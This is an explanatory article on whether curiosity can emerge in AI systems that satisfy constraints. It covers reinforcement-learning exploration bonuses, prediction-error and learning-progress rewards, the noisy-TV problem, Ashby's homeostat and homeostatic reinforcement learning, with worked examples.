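# Can constraint satisfaction produce curiosity in AI systems?

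## The question and the ideas it depends on

Curiosity is, roughly, a motivation to find things out for their own sake. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, settle for the loose formula "drive state for information", which groups curiosity with hunger and thirst. In artificial intelligence, engineers have mostly built something like it deliberately, by giving a learning system extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely encountered, so that it learns to look for them. It is much less clear whether anything like curiosity can appear in a system that gets no reward for novelty and has only constraints to satisfy, or no task at all. A constraint is a condition that behaviour must meet. It separates allowed behaviours from forbidden ones but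 does not rank the allowed ones.

Suppose an engineer puts a wheeled robot in a house and instructs it only to keep its battery charged. The robot could do this by staying on its charging dock indefinitely, but over a few days it visits every room. Is the robot curious?

That depends on what produces the visits. The robot's program might pick doors at random, favour rooms the robot has not yet entered, or look for a second socket in case the first one fails. Someone with only a floor plan and a log of the robot's positions could have trouble telling these causes apart, though only some of them are much like curiosity.

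### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot, its room and remaining charge), takes an action (go through a door, return to the dock) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. Choosing actions purely at random is also a policy, and Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, a philosophical account of curiosity in animals and machines, points out that it may be a fine one to start from. Reward is a number that the agent receives, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more of it. A chess program might get +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

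Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent needs an exchange rate between now and later. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. This matters for exploration, because the benefits of knowing the house better usually come later. Some states also cut the future short. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, give an empty battery as an example of a terminal state, one from which the agent can do nothing further.

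An agent exploits what it has learned when it takes the action it currently rates highest. If it only exploits, it may miss something better, so it also has to explore. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and the top-rated action otherwise.

Random exploration works poorly when reward is rare. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot with a ball out of its reach. The robot's hand can push a joystick, the joystick steers a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. Suppose the robot earns reward only when the ball moves. Most random sequences of arm movements never touch the joystick, and nearly all earn nothing, so the learning algorithm has no reward to learn from. Problems like this are a large part of why engineers became interested in curiosity.

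Learning does not require curiosity, though. Nagel argues that completely incurious agents still pick up knowledge as a by-product of pursuing reward, and that in some environments they perform as well as any agent could. So we can infer little from the house robot's good map about why it went from room to room.

### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

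$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, since its flips are never in doubt.

Information gain is how much you expect an observation to reduce your uncertainty about the world. Say you hold a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and you consider each equally likely, so your uncertainty is 1 bit. If you flip it once, a quarter of the time you will see tails, which tells you the coin is fair. The other three quarters of the time you will see heads, which raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3 and leaves you with about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average you will be left with 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the flip has an information gain of about 0.31 bits.

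The flip itself has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but only 0.31 of those bits are information about which coin you have. The other 0.5 bits are noise, because the result of any one flip is partly luck if the coin is fair. If you already know the coin is fair, every flip has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but teaches you nothing about the coin. An agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes would keep flipping it, while an agent that seeks informative ones would have no reason to. Even when you don't know which coin you have, the information gain shrinks as you learn. After ten heads in a row, you are nearly sure the coin has two heads, so an eleventh flip would tell you very little.

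### What psychologists mean by curiosity

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave the study of curiosity much of its modern vocabulary. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish translation of a 1966 article in *Science*, treats curiosity as the discomfort of lacking information, which motivates a search for it. Novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity bring on this state. Berlyne calls these properties "collative" because each depends on comparing one thing with another, such as what an animal sees now with what it saw before. He hypothesizes that they produce curiosity by setting incompatible responses in conflict.

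Entropy increases when there are more alternatives or when their probabilities are more equal, and two of Berlyne's experiments found the same pattern in curiosity. In both, people read literary quotations, each with a list of possible authors and the number of teachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked each author. People were more curious about the answer with three candidates than with two in one experiment, and their curiosity rose as the teachers' votes became more even in the other.

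Berlyne distinguished curiosity from "diversive" exploration, in which an animal seeks stimulation from any source that offers about the right amount of novelty or variety. A bored person flicking through television channels is an example. Berlyne thought the motives behind diversive exploration were probably quite different from curiosity, so a machine that explores in this way may not be curious.

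In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as an unpleasant kind of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in what they know. This helps explain why people are often most curious when they know a little. In one trivia study that Kidd and Hayden describe, people cared least about an answer when they had no clue or were already confident, and most when they had some idea but were unsure. According to *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, many researchers have dropped the claim that curiosity is unpleasant but kept the idea that it arises from a knowledge gap.

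### Four steps that are easy to run together

Variability means doing different things at different times, whether or not any of them is new. An ε-greedy robot has variability because it sometimes moves at random. If its random moves have taken it to the kitchen nine times and to the study once, that history does not make its next random move more likely to take it to the study.

Novelty-seeking is a preference for what the agent has rarely or never encountered, so it depends on the agent's own history. Rats have this preference. A rat that last went left in a T-shaped maze tends to go right the next time, and Nagel reports that this tendency mostly disappears when both arms quickly lead to the same place. The less familiar place attracts the rat, and the novelty of a different turn does not seem to be enough.

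Information-seeking means choosing actions because they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the world. It often coincides with novelty-seeking, since an agent tends to know little about unfamiliar places, but either can occur without the other. *Novelty is not surprise* notes that a novelty-seeker heads for rarely visited states even when it is sure where each action will lead.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, designed an experiment to distinguish seeking novelty from seeking information gain. Participants clicked through a network of images, choosing one of three buttons each time, until they reached one of three goal images worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, and they repeated this until they had done it five times. One button led into a region of 50 images where most clicks caused a random jump to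 another image in the region. Simulated agents that sought information gain visited the region less once they had learned how it worked, while those that sought novelty kept going back.

The 57 people in the analysis behaved more like the novelty-seekers. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal showed no sign of searching less as the rounds went on, but they had a reason to search, since better prizes existed. The more telling cases are the participants who had already found the 4-franc goal and still spent time among the random images. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that although the model summarises people's choices better than its rivals did, the actual thought process may be different. The simulated novelty-seekers still illustrate the conceptual point, because they are built to prefer the unfamiliar and go on preferring it where there is nothing left to find out.

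An agent can also seek information without curiosity. Kidd and Hayden give the example of someone who pays a small amount to learn a gamble's outcome before deciding whether to take it. The person wants the information for the money it will bring, and has no reason to keep paying once the betting stops. Many psychologists would not count this as curiosity in the strict sense. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, forages in a way that gathers both food and information about where food is.

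Functional curiosity is information-seeking that guides action and persists without an outside task, whether or not the system feels anything. Nagel collects some good evidence for it in animals and people. Rhesus monkeys will give up juice to learn the result of a gamble early, even when knowing cannot change it, and they give up more as the odds approach 50–50. In another study, people waiting in a room could pass the time by clicking trick pens. Pens with green stickers were harmless, red ones always gave a painful shock, and yellow ones might or might not. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, compared with 1.7 green and 1.0 red.

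One could test the house robot by putting a working charger in every room, so that knowing the house would do almost nothing for the battery. A robot that had been looking for spare sockets should lose its reason to investigate, and one with functional curiosity should carry on. But a robot could also carry on out of a habit it acquired when sockets were scarce. Kidd and Hayden raise a similar worry about monkeys that work for a chance to look around. The monkey may suspect that the view contains something useful, or evolution may have favoured gathering information in general because it is usually useful. Engineers can read a robot's objective, which helps, but training can leave habits that aren't specified in the objective.

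Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a paper about agents built on language models. They distinguish acting to learn from merely learning while acting. In their account, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve. It must also keep the improvement after the observations have dropped out of the text the model can take in at once. An agent that investigated intelligently and then forgot everything could have functional curiosity but would fail this last condition. Their standard is looser in one respect, because an agent can count as curious even when a person has told it what to investigate.

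### "Goal-free" and "emergent"

People who call an agent goal-free may mean only that it has no task reward. Oudeyer's humanoid robot, for example, can run without any reward for moving a ball, but it still works on goals that it, not the engineer, chooses, such as pushing a joystick in a certain direction.

The phrase can also mean that the agent has no preferred outcomes. Moreno-Bote and colleagues defend the maximum occupancy principle, the proposal that agents act to keep the variety of their future actions and states as large as possible. Such an agent maximises this variety, but no particular room or object is valuable to it in itself. It looks for food or power because running out of either would end the variety.

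In the strongest sense, a goal-free agent has no objective at all, like a robot whose motors run on random numbers. The battery robot does not clearly fit any of these categories, because its only instruction rules out one outcome and does not rank the others.

A behaviour is "emergent", as the term is used here, when the objective, the constraints and the instructions do not name it. Exploring the house is emergent if the robot does it to find spare sockets and its instruction mentions only the battery, but not if an engineer rewards the robot for entering new rooms. Aimless drifting would also be emergent, so calling a behaviour emergent does not establish how close it is to curiosity.

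Psychology offers some precedent for curiosity that is not explicitly represented anywhere in the system. Nagel discusses an early proposal by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who compared curiosity with fear. Just as a frightened animal runs and ends up safe without having any idea of safety, a curious one may investigate and end up knowing something without having any idea of knowledge. (Carruthers later added internal signals that something is unknown or that learning is under way.) In *The Curious U*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) compare seven theories of human curiosity and reach a related conclusion. They argue that simple reactions to uncertainty or partial familiarity could steer a learner towards whatever it can learn most from, even if no part of the learner tracks how much it is learning.

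## Rewarding novelty directly: visit counts, prediction error and learning progress

The most direct way to get a machine to look for new things is to pay it for finding them. Engineers do this with an intrinsic reward, a number that the agent computes from its own experience and not from its success at a task. They usually add it to the task's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

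where β sets the exchange rate between the two. An agent without a task has only the intrinsic term. There is no mystery about why such an agent explores, which makes it a good standard of comparison for a system that has only constraints. But there are several ways to measure novelty, and the choice affects whether the agent learns much from its exploring.

### Counting visits

The simplest design keeps a tally N(s) of the agent's visits to each state s and pays a bonus of

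$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Suppose the house robot has again been to the kitchen nine times and the study once. With β = 1, the kitchen is worth 0.33 and the study 1, so this robot, unlike the ε-greedy one, prefers the study.

The square root comes from statistics. When you estimate an average from n samples, your typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus roughly measures how wrong the agent may still be about a state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm that uses the bonus in this way. Their agent keeps a separate count n(s,a) for each action a in each state s, and it values the action at

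$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average reward the action has brought so far, and $\hat T$ is the observed frequency of each next state s′. The first two terms are the usual estimate of immediate and future reward. The last term raises the estimate for actions the agent has seldom tried. The agent always takes the action with the highest value and needs no random moves.

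This is known as optimism under uncertainty. If one slot machine has paid 0.6 on average over 100 plays and another has paid 0.5 over 4 plays, then with β = 1 their scores are 0.7 and 1.0, so the agent plays the less familiar machine. If that machine is better, the agent earns more. If it keeps paying 0.5, its score falls to 0.7 by the 25th play as the agent learns more about it, and the agent soon returns to the other machine. Strehl and Littman prove that, with high probability, their agent acts almost optimally on all but a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

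In that algorithm, the bonus helps with the task by leading the agent to try unfamiliar actions that might earn reward. Without a task reward, the agent pursues only the bonus and goes wherever it has visited least. This is novelty-seeking but not quite information-seeking, because the bonus doesn't depend on how well the agent can already predict what will happen there.

### Counting things that never repeat

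Tallying visits works in a house with a few rooms, but it fails when the state is a camera image or a game screen, because hardly any image occurs twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with a pseudo-count, which works like a tally but also goes up when the agent sees similar images.

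They start with a predictor that has seen every screen the agent has seen and assigns each possible screen a probability. Let ρ be its probability for a particular screen, and let ρ′ be the probability it would assign after one more sighting of that screen. If the predictor worked from real tallies, with $\hat N$ sightings of the screen out of $\hat n$ in total, then

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

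Bellemare and colleagues assume that these equations hold for any predictor and solve them for $\hat N$. The first gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Substituting that into the second and rearranging gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

An unfamiliar screen changes the predictor a lot, so ρ′ − ρ is large compared with ρ and the pseudo-count is small. The pseudo-count grows as the screen becomes familiar and changes the predictor less.

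Suppose the robot's camera reports only one of four labels (kitchen, study, hall or bathroom), and the predictor adds one to each tally so that no label starts at zero. After n sightings, of which N were of the kitchen, ρ = (N+1)/(n+4) and ρ′ = (N+2)/(n+5). The formula gives a pseudo-count of N + 1, whatever n is. At the start, ρ = 0.25 and ρ′ = 0.4, so the pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 1. The extra one is the imaginary sighting that the predictor added to the kitchen's tally. With β = 1, the kitchen's bonus is 1 before the robot has seen it, 0.5 after 3 sightings and 0.1 after 99.

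The method becomes more useful when the predictor generalises. Bellemare and colleagues used one that predicts each pixel of a shrunken grey image from the pixels around it. They tested it on the Atari game *Freeway*, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes look partly alike. Which images count as new to the agent therefore depends on which ones its predictor treats as similar.

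The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys. Points are so rare that most earlier agents had scored close to zero. After 50 million frames, an agent with the pseudo-count bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without it had visited two. By 100 million frames the average score was 3,439, the highest reported at the time. Ostrovski and colleagues then used neural networks as the predictor in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), and noted that the theory requires the predictor to learn more slowly over time, as a simple tally does. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another 2017 variant, by Martin and colleagues, that computes the pseudo-count from features of a state.

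Bellemare and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the information gained from a screen is at most $1/\hat N$. The pseudo-count bonus should therefore encourage at least as much exploration as a bonus for information gain would. However, this information is about how often each screen turns up, and an agent could know that very well and still have little idea of what its actions do.

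### Paying for surprise

Prediction-error curiosity deals with actions more directly. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and its reward is the size of the model's error. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this method back at least to work Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991.

One measure of the model's error is surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where p is the probability that the model gave to what happened. The reward is 1 bit for an event with a probability of one half, 3 bits for an event with a probability of one eighth, and zero for an event with a probability of one. The reward comes after the surprise, so the agent learns to return to places that have surprised it. Each visit also gives the model more data to train on. Once the model can predict a place well, the agent gets little reward there and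 has a reason to move on.

Predicting every pixel of an image is difficult, and much of what changes in an image has nothing to do with the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, therefore uses two networks. The first is trained to infer which action the agent took from the situations before and after it, so it has to learn features of the image that reflect what the agent did. The second predicts those features, and its error is the reward. If a curtain flutters in the robot's kitchen, the features can leave out its movement, because it doesn't help the first network infer which way the robot drove.

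Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents using only this kind of reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Although the agents never saw the score during training, those with Pathak's features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one agent discovered 11 levels. When a curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator.

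These results make curiosity look somewhat more effective than it is, because games are an unusually favourable test. Burda and colleagues point out that designers lay out games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to score points. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, exploring and scoring were so weakly related that the curious agent did worse than a random one.

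With curiosity built in, the agents also learned to stay alive, although their reward included nothing for survival. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-game signal, since it can reveal a lot about how to score. To the agent, death was just a jump back to the start of the game. It had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so dying earned it little reward.

In a later paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the prediction of the future with an arbitrary task. They froze a neural network with random weights and trained a second network to reproduce its output for each screen. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the second network's error roughly measures how unfamiliar a screen is. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the error on new examples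 of a digit fell as the network trained on more examples of that digit.

With both this bonus and the game score, agents averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and the best often found 22 of the 24 rooms. With the bonus alone, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. The novelty bonus does not account for all of the improvement since 2016. Most of these runs used nearly two billion frames, about twenty times as many as the earlier agent's 100 million, and by 2018 an agent with no bonus could average about 2,500 points.

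The bonus also did little to help agents plan ahead. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish, the player has to leave two easy doors shut and save two keys for the end. Agents rarely found this strategy. After collecting all the points they could reliably get, they often took risks instead, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' past experience.

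### The noisy television

Suppose an agent gets its reward from failing to predict what it sees, and it finds a television showing static. It can never predict the next frame, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

A short derivation shows where the trouble lies. Let x be an outcome and let θ stand for how the world really works, for example whether a coin is fair or two-headed. The agent does not know θ, so its prediction p(x) is an average over the possibilities it still considers. For any outcome, we can write the surprise as

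$$-\log p(x) = \log \frac{p(x|\theta)}{p(x)} - \log p(x|\theta)$$

This must hold, because the two terms containing $\log p(x|\theta)$ cancel out. Now average over everything that might happen, given what the agent believes. The left side becomes the expected surprise. The first term on the right becomes the information gain, the amount that x is expected to reveal about θ. The last term becomes the entropy that would remain even if the agent knew θ exactly, which is noise:

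$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{information gain} + \text{irreducible noise}$$

Elmoznino and colleagues prove this for an agent that learns about an environment step by step. The result also explains why the first flip of the coin that was either fair or two-headed split into 0.31 bits of information and 0.5 bits of noise. If that flip comes up tails, an agent rewarded for surprise will value the coin more than before, even though it has nothing left to learn from it.

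As the 54-environment study notes, an agent can also fail to predict something because its model is too simple or because it can't see everything that matters, and this affects the reward in the same way as real randomness.

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they created it in a maze. The agent earned a single point for reaching the farthest of nine rooms. Agents without curiosity never found that room, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time.

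The problem later arose unintentionally in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen oscillated between two rooms, because at the boundary it could not know whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for Burda and colleagues' frozen-network method. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the bonus in that method doesn't depend on whether the agent could have known which screen would come next.

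Counting visits also helps in some cases. If the television switches at random among ten channels, a count bonus will fade as the agent sees each channel repeatedly, while an agent rewarded for surprise will keep receiving about 3.3 bits for each change of channel. Static is harder because every frame is different. The count bonus will fade only if the predictor used to compute it treats frames of static as similar.

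### Paying for improvement

A more general remedy is to reward the agent for how much its predictions improve, and not for how bad they are. This is learning progress. Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991 as well, and Oudeyer and colleagues took it up in their 2007 work on how robots might develop. Elmoznino and colleagues write it as

$$r = \log p_{\text{after}}(x) - \log p_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{before}}(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to an outcome in advance, and $p_{\text{after}}(x)$ is the probability that it gives to the same outcome after learning from it. Noise makes the prediction poor before and equally poor after, so subtraction removes it. A frame of static earns nothing unless the model manages to memorise it.

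We can check this with the coin. If the first flip is heads, the predicted chance of heads rises from 75% to 83%, which is 0.15 bits of progress. If it is tails, the predicted chance of tails rises from 25% to 50%, which is 1 bit. The average is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.36 bits. This is slightly more than the information gain, because the calculation tests the model on the same flip it has just learned from.

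| What you know about the coin | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or two-headed, equally likely | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Certainly fair | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning progress is harder to compute than surprise. In the obvious implementation, the agent has to update its model after each observation and then test it again, which is slow for a large neural network. (Elmoznino and colleagues investigate whether models that learn from their input, without any change to their weights, could avoid this cost.)

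*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces an approximation that needs less computation. One network predicts what will happen next, and a second predicts how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's actual error. Hou and colleagues first compared an image that always stayed the same with one that changed to a random digit. Their reward fell to about zero for both after around 150 steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two differently. A method that rewards images for being unlike remembered ones continued to favour the random digits.

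They also tested exploration in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley, and measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent reached. In one version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Adding this action cut coverage from 91% to 13% for Pathak's method, from 46% to 28% for random network distillation, and only from 77% to 67% for learning progress. The features in Pathak's method are supposed to leave out whatever the agent doesn't control, but here the agent itself switched on the noise, which may be why they gave so little protection.

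Without the noise, however, learning progress did much worse than several rivals, which reached about 90%. So in a predictable world, an agent can explore more by seeking surprise or novelty. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hou and colleagues report that their agent needed 20 million steps to reach scores that took random network distillation 40 to 50 million, a gain in speed rather than final score.

Learning progress may not be the only way to avoid the noisy-television problem. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent whose reward was based on learned representations of how states follow one another in time visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a noisy region.

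Rewards for information gain have a theoretical advantage over rewards for prediction error. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a bonus for information gain shrinks to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. A bonus for prediction error is not guaranteed to fade, and one that never does can permanently distract the agent from its task. Because its bonus fades, an agent rewarded for information gain would also stop exploring a world it had fully learned. A bored person might then turn to what Berlyne called diversive exploration, but the agent would need another reward to do so.

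### What curious robots learned and then lost

*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) studied two simulated robots over 100,000 short episodes with prediction error as their only reward. One was an arm with two cubes in a bin, and the other was a small humanoid on a flat floor.

The arm began by pushing both cubes around and found that they were easier to pick up after it pushed them up the bin's sloping sides. After about 15,000 episodes it came to prefer the red cube and spent long periods lifting it. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting was attractive because the model's predictions could then also be wrong about height. By 25,000 episodes the arm no longer needed the slopes. Later it carried cubes out of the work area, balanced them on their edges and corners, and finally moved both at once.

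The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. An episode ended early, reducing the reward, if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. It then learned to stumble back and forth, swing its arms for longer steps and stand on one foot. After about 40,000 episodes it learned to catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to discover how to sit down without tilting its hips past the limit. It exercised on the ground for a while before returning to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps.

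The rule about the hips is a constraint, and it strongly affected what the humanoid did. But the prediction error, not the rule, gave the humanoid a reason to try sitting after it had learned to stand.

The robot could lose any of these skills after mastering it. It earns reward for lifting a cube only while its model predicts lifting badly, and practice improves the model. The robot then earns more reward for other behaviour, and training the same network on that behaviour overwrites the old skill. This is called catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when their training data changes. The humanoid returned to balancing after about 70,000 episodes and added variations to it, so old behaviour could reappear, but the objective included nothing to preserve it.

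Groth and colleagues got around this by saving a copy of the arm's policy every 100 episodes. They trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it draw on five of the saved copies, chosen at random from one period of the arm's history. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes helped about as much as intermediate rewards that people had designed for the purpose.

This is decent but limited evidence that curiosity can produce useful skills. The test covered only one task, which the arm was already practising during part of that period. Each of the two timelines follows a single run, and the descriptions come from people watching the robots. Groth and colleagues write that the arm was investigating the stability of the cubes, but we can only be sure that it balanced them in positions where its model made large errors.

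### Novelty written as a constraint

Lifting, sitting down and staying alive are emergent in these systems because the objective doesn't specify them. Novelty-seeking is not emergent, even in agents with no task that people call goal-free, because an engineer wrote it into the reward.

Rewards and constraints are not as far apart as they may seem, however. Caron and colleagues point out that adding an intrinsic reward to a task reward can also be seen as solving a problem with a constraint:

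$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{task}}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}\Big] \ge \eta$$

In words, the agent should do as well as it can at the task while collecting at least η of novelty or information. If we remove the task, only the constraint remains, and if η is high enough, every way of satisfying it involves exploring. In this form, constraint satisfaction can produce novelty-seeking. It would differ slightly from the rewarded kind, because a robot would have no reason to look further once it had met its quota. But the engineer has again specified the novelty, this time in the constraint. The harder case is a constraint that doesn't refer to novelty or information, such as the house robot's instruction to keep its battery charged.

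## What constraints do on their own

The house robot's instruction to keep its battery charged allows it to sit on its dock all day, or to tour the house as long as it gets back in time to recharge. The behaviours that meet every constraint make up the feasible set. The robot can carry out only one of them at a time, and the instruction doesn't determine which. The selection rule is whatever does determine it, and could be a line of code, a habit left over from training or a random number generator.

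If the feasible set contains at least one behaviour that doesn't explore, such as staying on the dock, the robot could meet its constraints without exploring, so if it does explore, the selection rule must be the reason. If every behaviour in the feasible set involves exploring, a robot that stopped exploring would break a constraint, either because the constraint itself requires novelty or because the robot can't get what it needs without looking for it. A robot that has already broken a constraint may also have to try things until it is back within the limits.

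### Searching until the trouble stops

In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that searched for new settings only when something was wrong. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing away from a central position, and its electrical settings determined how each magnet's movement affected the others. If a magnet swung past a fixed limit, some of the settings jumped to new random values. The settings kept changing until the magnets settled within their limits, and then stayed as they were.

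Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes "training" three of the units. He pushed the first unit and wanted the second to move the opposite way. On the first two trials it moved the same way, and each time he punished the machine by forcing the third unit past its limit, which changed the settings. On the third trial the second unit moved the opposite way, so he left the third unit alone, and the machine gave the same response on the fourth and fifth trials. Ashby points out that ending the punishment after a right response matters as much as giving it after a wrong one.

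The machine kept the first settings that worked and had no way of looking for better ones, though someone who saw only the first three trials might think it was experimenting. Ashby thought animals adapt in a similar way. If an owner punishes a dog whenever it jumps into a chair, the settings in its nervous system that lead to jumping will change, and settings that keep it on the floor will last. Ashby admitted that there was almost no direct evidence for such settings in living things.

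What a machine like this searches for depends on its limits and on the signals it receives. Ashby imagined a mobile version that seeks bright light. A red filter in front of it would make it seek red places, and a green filter would make it seek green ones. If an engineer replaced the filter with a device that made unfamiliar places look bright, the machine should seek novelty, but the engineer would have supplied the novelty-seeking by building the device.

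The economist Herbert Simon argued that people and other organisms usually "satisfice", meaning they accept an option that meets their standards rather than hold out for the best one. A shopper who finds one brand of jam acceptable may buy it every month and never learn what the others taste like. They would have a reason to look again if the recipe got worse or their standards rose.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning replaces the homeostat's random jumps with learned behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of levels, such as glucose and body temperature, each with an ideal value called a set point. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

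$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the level of variable i at time t, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and m and n control how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose energy is the only variable, with a set point of 5 and m = n = 1. If an animal with an energy level of 2 eats a meal worth 2 units, its drive falls from 3 to 1, so its reward is 2. If it eats the same meal at the set point, its drive rises from 0 to 2, so its reward is −2.

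Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward, with a discount on the future, also keeps its discounted deviations as small as possible. We can see why by adding up the rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\big] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent can't change its starting point $D(H_0)$, so it can earn more only by shrinking the sum on the right. Without a discount, all the states between the first and last would cancel out, so an agent that nearly starved and then ate its fill would earn as much as one that was never hungry.

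A set point ranks states by their distance from the ideal, so it is not quite a constraint. But like the battery instruction, it gives a reward that doesn't depend on whether anything is new. At the set point, no outcome can give the agent an immediate reward above zero.

An agent whose needs are met can still have reason to act. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop shrank daily and was gone by the eighth day. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, and simulated agents with a homeostatic reward learned to do the same. Similarly, a robot that regulates its charge could learn to look for spare sockets while its battery is full.

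This kind of reward can also produce varied behaviour. In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent in the survival game Crafter learned to forage, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters, although its reward came only from the state of its simulated body. These skills are emergent, but they all help to keep the agent alive, so they are weak evidence of functional curiosity, which has to persist even when it does not aid survival.

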